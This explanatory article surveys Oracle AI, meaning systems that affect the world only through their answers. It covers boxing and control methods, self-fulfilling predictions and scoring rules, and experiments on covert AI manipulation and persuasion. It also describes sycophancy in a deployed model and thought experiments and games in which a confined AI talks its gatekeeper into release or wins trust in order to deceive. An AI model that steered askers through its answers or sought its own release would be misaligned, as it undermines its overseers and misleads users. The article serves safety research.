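# Oracle AIs: how systems that only answer questions may influence the world, and how they could be designed not to

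## What is an Oracle AI?

An Oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. A person or institution (the asker) puts a question to it, the system returns an answer, and any further effects come from people reading the answer and acting on it. The Oracle has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, says the idea apparently came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It classes Oracles as a proposed solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get a capable AI system to do what people would want of it.

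An Oracle is defined by its output channel, so it could be a neural network or a hand-written planner, and it may or may not pursue goals. Most writers have in mind a system far more capable than any human, and *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, makes superintelligence part of the concept. But the difficulties with Oracles don't depend on superintelligence, since even a moderately good stock forecaster has them.

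### Genies, sovereigns and tools

Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into types. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. For malaria, an oracle would describe a vaccine when asked, a genie would produce and distribute one on command and then stop, and a sovereign with an interest in human health would produce and distribute one without waiting for a command.

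The boundaries between these types are blurry. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, since a person who builds whatever an oracle describes has turned it into a slow genie. He therefore treated the types as different approaches to control, not different levels of ability. He also remarked that anyone planning to confine a genie behind strong physical barriers might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions, which would make it an oracle. Arbital's *Oracle*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as genies whose only task is to answer questions safely.

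Bostrom's remaining type is the tool, a system that nobody designed to pursue goals. A route planner, for example, only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. "Tool" describes how a system works inside and "oracle" describes what it outputs, so one system can be both. Bostrom allowed for an oracle to be either a mere tool or a rational agent restricted to answering. His example of an oracle that already exists is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Nobody needs to control a calculator, because the product of two numbers is the same whoever reads it and the device has no range of acceptable answers to choose from. The Oracles that worry researchers take questions about people, markets and technologies, where the right answer can depend on who reads it and the system can choose among several acceptable answers.

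LessWrong's entry also gives a finer classification by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. It separates Oracles that have goals from systems that merely compute outputs from inputs, and divides the latter into three types. An Advisor answers the question of what people should do. A Question-Answerer takes a question and data about the world and computes a reply. A Predictor takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data. Predictors get most of the attention in the mathematical work because people can later check a prediction against what happened. The entry lists influence through predictions as a possible danger even for Predictors, which by definition have no goals.

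### Why people wanted one

Suppose a laboratory has built a system with a great deal of knowledge, but nobody can verify its aims. Letting it act would be reckless, but switching it off would waste that knowledge. An Oracle AI is attractive because only asking the system questions looks like a way to get the knowledge without the risk.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more careful case in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He argued that even imperfect physical confinement is worth having, because it removes the countless clever ways of escaping that a system with access to factories would have. He also argued that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build very different values into an autonomous AI, but would all specify a safe Oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. That specification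 is much shorter than a description of any of those groups' values. Using length of description as a rough guide to difficulty, Armstrong concluded that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe Oracle.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "accurately". Muehlhauser reaches the opposite conclusion in his classification. He argues that an Oracle with goals still has a channel to the world and, if very capable, could do a lot through it, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could specify such goals could skip the Oracle and build a friendly autonomous AI directly. The crux is whether requiring accuracy leaves only one possible answer. It does for a sum, but "How should we treat this disease?" has many accurate answers, which differ in what they mention, what they leave out and what the reader is likely to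 do next. Restricting the Oracle to questions with a single right answer makes it much less useful. Arbital gives the example of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory, which people might be able to build safely but nobody knows how to use to save the world.

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept reinventing the idea of an Oracle AI because they believed, wrongly in his view, that a system that only answers questions would need no goals. The first long treatment was *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which analysed and criticised methods for controlling an Oracle. Armstrong's shorter companion paper groups these methods into three kinds. Capability control means physical and informational barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no moving parts for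 the system to command, and explosives around it with a gatekeeper willing to set them off. Checks and balances are meant to catch misbehaviour early, for example by testing a random sample of the answers. Motivational control means shaping what the system is trying to do.

Armstrong thought that engineers already had a good idea of how to do capability control and that checks were probably too uncertain to rely on, so research could gain most by focusing on motivation. Motivation is also the hardest part. A programmer writing a rule that keeps "the Oracle" in its box has to define the Oracle, and the definition has to cover copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and different programs that behave the same way. Training by reward avoids the need to spell this out, but makes it much harder to check what the system has learned.

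The 2012 abstract concludes that an Oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". LessWrong's entry paraphrases this as Oracles probably being safer, while the companion paper calls them "strictly safer". The strongest wording is right in a narrow sense, since an unconfined system could send exactly the same text and do other things too. But it doesn't account for how people behave around a system they think is safe. They may consult it on matters they would never hand over to an unconfined system, and the companion paper warns that an Oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

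*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues as a prominent modern example of an Oracle AI. This proposed non-agentic system combines a model of the world with a machine for answering questions about it. The paper also repeats the 2012 warning that isolation gives little protection if an Oracle AI is misaligned with its users.

Today's commercial systems only partly fit the definition. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) notes that people use language models to generate suggestions, help with decisions and carry out automated tasks. In the first two uses, a chat model works as an Oracle because it returns text to a reader, who then decides what to do. An agent that runs code, edits files or sends messages is not an Oracle, because it changes things without anyone reading an answer and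 acting on it. The same model can be either, depending on the software around it. Chat models also differ from theoretical Oracles in their training. Developers rely largely on existing text and ratings of the models' replies, and seldom wait to see whether a prediction comes true before rewarding the model.

### The answer as a channel of influence

Even a perfectly confined Oracle can influence the world through its answers. For example, an Oracle might sit in a sealed room that no signal can enter or leave, except that once a week a clerk carries in a question and carries out a written answer. One week, the question is which company's shares will rise the most. A newspaper prints the Oracle's answer, investors who trust the Oracle buy the shares, and the price goes up.

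Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed Oracle can affect the world through its answers. One of their examples is a forecast that a share will rise, which may fulfil itself. They think the worst questions to ask are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, because the Oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

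An Oracle's answer can go wrong in several ways. It may be false, as when the recommended shares fall and the people who bought them lose money. It may be true but misused, as when an Oracle correctly explains how to make a poison to someone who wants to poison another person. Bostrom notes in his chapter that even an Oracle that works exactly as intended can be misused like this. Finally, the Oracle may have selected the answer for its effect, as when it named that company because naming it would push the price up, although a different company would have been as good a choice on the merits, or better.

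The remedies for error and misuse are fairly well understood in outline. The companion paper suggests guarding against error by asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively checking perhaps a thousand answers picked at random after the Oracle has given them. An institution can guard against misuse by controlling who gets to ask. Neither remedy helps much with an answer selected for its effect. The asker may mean well, and an auditor who checks the share forecast a week later will find that the Oracle was right.

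A manipulative answer need not contain any false statements. Armstrong and O'Rourke see very weak versions of manipulative Oracles in news aggregators, programs that reinforce what readers already think by choosing which stories to show them, even if every story is accurate.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that people consult an oracle to be informed, and therefore moved, by what it reports, so influence is not in itself a fault. A flood warning, for example, fails if nobody acts on it. Heitzig worries about cases where several answers would each turn out right once announced. Something has to settle which one the Oracle gives, and a capable system could steer that choice towards outcomes it favours. The test for a suspicious answer is therefore whether the system would have answered differently if the consequences of answering had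 been different. The designs for safer Oracles aim to prevent the system from choosing answers for their effects.

### Episodes and proper scoring rules

Whether an Oracle can gain reward from the effects of its answers depends on how and when its designers reward it. The theory divides an Oracle's work into episodes, each lasting from a question to the reward for answering it. An episodic Oracle's goals don't extend beyond the current episode. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the Oracle is given a list of companies and names the one whose stock it expects to do best over the next week. People act on the information, and after the week the Oracle gets a reward based on how its pick ranked, which ends the episode. With five companies, the reward is 1 if the pick performed best, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if it came second, third or fourth, and 0 if it came last.

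They call the episodic condition crucial for an Oracle restricted to pre-approved answers. An Oracle whose reward depends on many questions could give a series of replies that are each harmless but dangerous in combination, while an episodic Oracle gains nothing by influencing what happens after its episode ends. The episodic condition doesn't stop people's reactions from affecting the reward in the stock example, because people act on the answer before the week ends, while the episode is still running.

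The other part is the reward formula, and the standard choice for forecasts is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the highest reward on average when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The most common one uses squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between its report and that number.

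Say a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.3² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 to sound more confident, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For a belief p and a report q, the expected loss works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the unavoidable loss from uncertainty about the event. The second is a penalty for reporting something other than the belief, and it is zero only when q = p.

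Not every reasonable-looking formula has this property. Charging the plain gap instead of its square seems just as fair, but it rewards exaggeration:

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain error, a forecaster that is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty.

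Squared error belongs to a large family. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the general recipe for forecasting a quantity F, such as a share price, with a single number o. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upwards) and pay the forecaster

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

The forecaster's expected payment is the height of the tangent to the graph of g at o, measured at the forecaster's true expectation of F. The tangent lies below the graph everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster does best by making it touch at the true expectation, which means reporting that expectation. With g(o) = o², the payment equals F² minus the squared error. Armstrong and O'Rourke drop the F² because the Oracle has no influence over it, which leaves the ordinary squared-error rule.

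This argument depends on the forecast not influencing the outcome. The calculation kept the probability at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reported, which is safe for tomorrow's rain because a forecast doesn't change the weather. That assumption is often wrong for a share price, an election or the success of a company looking for investors, and Heitzig calls it unlikely that an answer has no effect on the outcome. When a published forecast changes the probability of what it predicts (researchers call this performative prediction), the Oracle can lower its loss under the same scoring rule either by estimating the outcome better or by picking an answer that makes the outcome easier to match.

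## How far can answers alone sway people?

An Oracle with something to gain from steering its readers is dangerous only if its text can steer them. Several groups have measured how much text from a language model sways readers. In most of these experiments, a participant chats with a model that can only reply, which is close to an Oracle's situation. The main difference is that the model usually gets several turns, while the simplest Oracle gives one answer.

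### Against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026, and published their analysis plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect compared with that control, in points on the rating scale.

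| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, they had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved by only 1 point, too little to distinguish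 from chance.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of these claims predicted persuasion very well across all the groups, human and AI. Keeping an Oracle's answers short may therefore not make it safe, since it could still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

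Stating an opinion on a survey costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

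Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few people outside a survey would spend 14 minutes with a chatbot on a policy they hadn't asked about. An Oracle would have one advantage, since its readers come with a question and want the answer. Many uses of an Oracle also need only a brief effect, as with a share tip, which has to persuade the reader just until they place the order.

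### What makes the text persuasive

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. It had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and mostly varied one feature at a time, such as the model's size, instructions or training.

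In the small comparison most relevant to Oracles, some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the messages, a difference of about 3 to 3.6 points. Those figures imply that the single message moved opinion by about 7 points, so a one-shot answer has perhaps a third less effect than a conversation.

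Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Of the eight strategies the researchers wrote into the instructions, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be persuasive.

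The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and the predictor picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that runs on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The setup is a crude version of an Oracle choosing among acceptable answers by their effect on the reader.

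Overall, automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. Picking replies by their predicted effect also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people, so punishing an Oracle for false statements would not necessarily remove its influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes many claims probably gets more of them wrong as a by-product. A better-informed system could make just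 as many true claims and, as far as these data show, persuade just as well.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Experiments with an adviser that conceals its aim resemble the use of an Oracle more closely than debate experiments do. Participants in a debate experiment can usually see which side the other party is on, whereas people who ask an Oracle a question expect neutral information.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people a choice of four options, one good and three harmful. The financial scenarios included buying a fitness tracker, where one harmful option was a product that might not exist and another had a low price but an expensive subscription. The emotional scenarios included a quarrel with a close friend. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and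 rated them again.

The adviser had three versions. A neutral one had instructions to serve the participant. A manipulative one had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions offered 100 points for getting the participant to choose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same target and scoring, plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

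In the emotional scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser and in 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative advisers. For the neutral adviser, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% and its results section gives 28.3%, so the exact gap between the advisers is uncertain, but it is large either way. The list of techniques made almost no difference to participants' choices. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the plain manipulative adviser helpful, and only 13% mentioned without prompting that it might have an ulterior motive.

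These numbers are probably higher than they would be for real purchases. The participants played customers spending someone else's budget, and the products had no brand names and did not exist outside the experiment, so nobody could look up a review. The advisers also had the results of each participant's personality test.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a bigger version at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Every participant saw slanted information. One third read it on cards, one third talked to a model with a covert goal and instructions not to deceive or invent anything, and one third talked to a model with the same goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants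 could act on their final view by signing a petition, asking for professional advice or giving up part of their bonus.

On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of four measures, with no detectable difference between the two, even though one was much more manipulative. An automated judge found appeals to fear, guilt-tripping or similar tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. On investments, both versions did better than the cards at changing minds, and the manipulative instructions helped on one measure. On supplements, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, so having one doesn't guarantee influence. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

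Two separate teams thus found that an adviser with a hidden aim needs few manipulative tricks to sway people. Smaller projects have begun to study everyday advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave conversational agents incentives that participants learned about only afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) starts from the premise that agents with hidden incentives can measurably shift beliefs in the short term, and tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect users. Given the DeepMind results, a disclosure tool that looks for manipulative wording would miss much of the influence, which comes from replies without such wording.

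### Is advice of unknown intent worth having?

All of these participants had reason to trust their adviser. A careful asker would know that the Oracle might be hostile, and could give its answers less weight. A proposal by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy, Olle Häggström and Stuart Armstrong is about whether the answers would still be of any use to such an asker.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes building two kinds of chess adviser, both far stronger than the player. One would be built to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would get one at random, knowing the odds but not which kind it is, and would receive a message from it before each move. The odds of a hostile adviser would be high enough that obeying every message would be worse than ignoring them all. Programs would fill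 every role at first, including the player's, so that training could use millions of games. Humans could take over as players later.

The experiment would measure how low the adviser's chance of being friendly can fall before the player ignores its advice. For a well-trained player, a threshold of 40% would be less encouraging for Oracles than one of 20%. To check whether the advice influences the player, the experimenters would have it commit to a move first, then choose between that move and the adviser's suggestions.

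The hostile adviser can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. It may have to give good advice first to earn trust, which risks helping the player into a winning position. The friendly adviser can't just name the best move and expect the player to trust it, because the best move in chess sometimes looks absurd to a human. A hostile adviser could also write anything the friendly one writes to prove its good intentions.

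Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when good advice proves good intentions. The player opens two doors out of many. One door hides a large prize, say worth 10, and another hides a small one worth 1. The adviser knows where the prizes are and recommends a door before each choice. A hostile adviser would never reveal the large prize, because it would give the player 10 just to keep them from getting 1. So if the first tip leads to the large prize, the player can safely trust the second.

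Now suppose there is also a trap, and the player loses 100 by opening it second. A hostile adviser will give away 10 to inflict a loss of 100, so it copies the friendly adviser's first tip. If the two kinds are equally common, following the second tip is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 on average, and the player should ignore it even though the first tip was perfect. A good record is reassuring only when a hostile adviser would lose more by building it than it could gain later. Askers tend to save their most important questions for an Oracle that has already proved itself, so the stakes rise after it has earned trust, as they do in the game with the trap.

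In 2023, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky, some LessWrong users tried a rough version of the chess experiment with human advisers instead of a neural network. LordWilmgaddark explained to potential recruits in *Deception chess* that an inexperienced player would face a medium-strength engine while taking advice from three stronger players, two of whom would lie to try to make the player lose.

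The player won the first game. The liars had mostly given sound advice in the first half to gain trust, and the engine made several mistakes. But the player hadn't worked out whom to believe, and afterwards gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. At one point the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that he thought was winning, and the player rejected it because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. Miller's group had predicted that friendly advisers would face this difficulty.

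In the second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were considerably stronger, and the liars won. With time running out, the player followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, though the honest adviser protested that it was a horrible blunder, and this effectively lost the game. The player had also misread chess notation several times and hadn't realised that there were two liars. The honest adviser found it hard to explain lines more than a move or two deep to a beginner, and so had to rely on general principles, which the liars could cite just as easily.

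The organiser never got beyond these two games. The skill gap, the engine and the player's grasp of the rules all differed between them, and nobody measured how the same players would have done without advice. Deception may well get easier as the skill gap widens, but one win and one loss can't establish that.

An older set of games gets more attention than it deserves. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text chat, with a volunteer as the gatekeeper who could release it, and the first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. The gatekeepers were also volunteers, and releasing the "AI" harmed nobody. At most, the games show that a sensible person could be talked into releasing an AI.

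### Sycophancy, and the missing motive

A model can also influence users without planning to or being instructed to. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chat models are trained partly on people's ratings, so if people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

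The persuasion experiments suggest that raters often can't tell when a pleasant reply is wrong, so they may not prevent this by marking such replies down. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, most of the customers whom the adviser steered towards bad purchases called it helpful. Training on ratings like these would reward the adviser for steering customers towards bad purchases.

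Sycophancy usually pushes people further in the direction they were already going, so its influence is limited. An Oracle that steers people towards a particular outcome would need some reason to prefer it, and almost none of the experiments address whether an Oracle would have one. Hackenburg's teams told their models to persuade, Sabour's wrote the scoring scheme into the adviser's instructions, and researchers gave even the gentler version of Gemini its covert goal. The results are evidence of how much a system could achieve with its answers if it were trying, but not of how often a system trained to answer accurately would start to try.

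## Why might an Oracle try to influence those who ask?

The simplest argument that an Oracle would try to influence people comes from a deliberately pessimistic model by Armstrong and O'Rourke. In the model, an Oracle that has been asked a question must choose one output from a list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Most of these outputs only end the episode. The output e is a text that eventually leads to the Oracle's release, which brings the highest possible reward, and no other ending brings as much. An Oracle that maximises its reward therefore chooses e, whatever the question.

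The proof is short because its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. They are that the Oracle chooses outputs by the reward that follows from them, that some text would get it released, and that it can find that text. Release must also earn more reward than a good answer, which is simply stipulated in the model. The persuasion experiments are relevant only to whether such a text exists, and they are weak evidence even on that, since moving an opinion by ten points is much easier than persuading someone to release an Oracle.

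Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the Oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because, they say, nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become, how easily answers can manipulate people or what precautions askers will take. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones, so their assumptions are not meant as predictions. The model is useful for stress-testing designs, but it isn't evidence that a system trained to forecast share prices would gain anything by getting out.

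The same reasoning covers outputs less dramatic than a text that leads to release. For example, e could be a share tip that moves the price, or any other answer whose effects raise the reward. The main question is whether a system trained only to be accurate would compare its answers by their effects.

### When an Oracle has something to gain

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a formal test for whether a system would benefit from influencing some part of the world. A causal influence diagram has one node for each variable, with special nodes for the system's decision and its reward. An arrow means one variable affects another, and an arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

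By their definition, a system has an intervention incentive on a variable X if controlling X as well as its own answers would let it expect more reward than controlling its answers alone:

max over π and c of V(π, c) > max over π of V(π)

Here π is the system's rule for answering, c is a way of controlling X, and V is the expected reward. For example, suppose an Oracle is penalized by the squared error of its forecast, and the event it is forecasting has a probability of 0.5. Its best report is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. If it could decide whether the event happens, it could make the event certain, report 1 and have zero loss. It therefore has an intervention incentive on the event.

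The definition requires numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram is enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible. Once any arrows that bring useless information to the decision are removed, an intervention incentive on X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from X to the reward. "Possible" means that some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce the incentive, so the test can rule one out but can't measure its strength.

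The diagram for a plain question-answering system has nodes for the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the world, so an arrow runs from the world to the reward, and the system has an incentive to influence the world. If people read the answer, another arrow runs from the answer to the world, which also gives the system the means to influence it. In one of the paper's examples, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, and investors lose confidence, which makes the prediction come true.

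A system that forecasts rain would also benefit from different weather, because it would score better in a desert. But its forecasts don't affect the weather, so this incentive is harmless. Everitt and colleagues compare it to wishing that gravity were weaker.

The test assumes that the system already chooses its answers to maximise reward, but a trained network may not do this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. The diagram shows only that an incentive to influence the world is present in a plain Oracle. Whether training reveals it depends on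 the training method.

### Four routes from accuracy to influence

Ordinary training seems to hide the incentive from the network. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error on some examples, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The calculation treats the correct answers as fixed, so it gives the network no credit for changing them.

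*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a system could still come to choose predictions for their effects. All of them matter because strictly proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when the outcome is closer to certain, so an Oracle that can make the world more predictable can score higher.

**Search.** An Oracle might consider several possible answers, estimate the score each would get, and give the one with the best estimate. Its developers could build in this search, or the network could learn it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi and Johannes, gives an example with two predictions that would each be accurate once announced. To illustrate this with a bank, suppose depositors trust the Oracle so much that announcing an 80% chance of the bank's failure makes the chance 80%, while announcing 30% makes it 30%. Under squared error, the expected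 loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first announcement and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second. An Oracle that searches for the best score therefore announces 80%, and the bank probably fails.

Gradient descent may not take an answer's effects into account, but developers also compare finished or half-trained models and keep the best ones. If they do this after the models' answers have affected the world, they may accidentally select the more manipulative models. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with very small systems.

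In one prediction test, a learner repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended guess was zero for both. But whenever it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing slightly more than 0.5 for the second number lowers this to about 1.25, because the first number is then always zero. This manipulation makes the current guess worse and reduces the error only in the next round.

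Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never found this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often manipulated the first number. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 had a lower loss, so the procedure copied it whether or not it modeled the effects of its guesses.

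The same team simulated a news site whose recommender predicted which type of article each user would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who saw what they liked came back more often. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with this training caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused less, so only fairly capable recommenders benefited from changing their users. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify it but doesn't measure how far real readers' interests drift.

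They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. It nearly eliminated the problem in the prediction test but did not work well on the simulated news site.

These experiments are old and their learners were tiny, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. A company might give clients two versions of a forecasting model for three months and keep the more accurate one. If that version was more accurate because clients acted on its forecasts and made them come true, the company would unknowingly have selected it for its influence on them. Hudson also lists economic competition as a selection pressure, which could select among whole companies in the same way.

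Developers might train an Oracle entirely on historical data, where its answers can't change anything, and then deploy it where it knows its answers can affect events. Its training doesn't determine how it will generalise to that situation.

Developers might one day build powerful models without gradient descent. The reassuring argument about gradients would then not apply, and whether an Oracle tried to influence those who ask would depend on what the new method rewarded.

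### Does answering well require an agent?

People have long disagreed about whether a capable Oracle could work without searching over its answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that a system needs goals even to decide how to think. It has to choose what information to gather, how to condense it and which possible response to give. To become superintelligent, it would also have to improve its own code. When a person asked the time answers "7:30", the answer depends on a watch they bought for that purpose and a brain that can read it, even though they don't feel they are pursuing a goal.

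Yudkowsky is right that good answers require a lot of optimisation, but an Oracle need not also optimise what happens after it answers. A chess program can search millions of positions for the best move without searching for ways to unnerve its opponent. One of Yudkowsky's examples of failure is a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions. An Oracle would only aim for this if its goals covered future questions, which is a further assumption.

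Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the opposite view in a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. The part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses Google Maps as an example of a "tool", a program that has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought that a much more capable system could work in the same way. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the idea with a system asked to prevent human suffering, which produces two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the system only displays its plans, a person can reject the first one.

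The program Karnofsky sketched goes through all the actions available to the user, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best action. It compares actions the user could take, but not reports it could show the user. It would produce the same report whether or not the user was likely to follow it, so it would have no incentive to persuade.

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that the sketch hid most of the difficulty. No program can check every possible action in a hard problem. Proving that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer took another 15. A planner that could improve on this would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so it would be much harder to understand than Karnofsky's loop.

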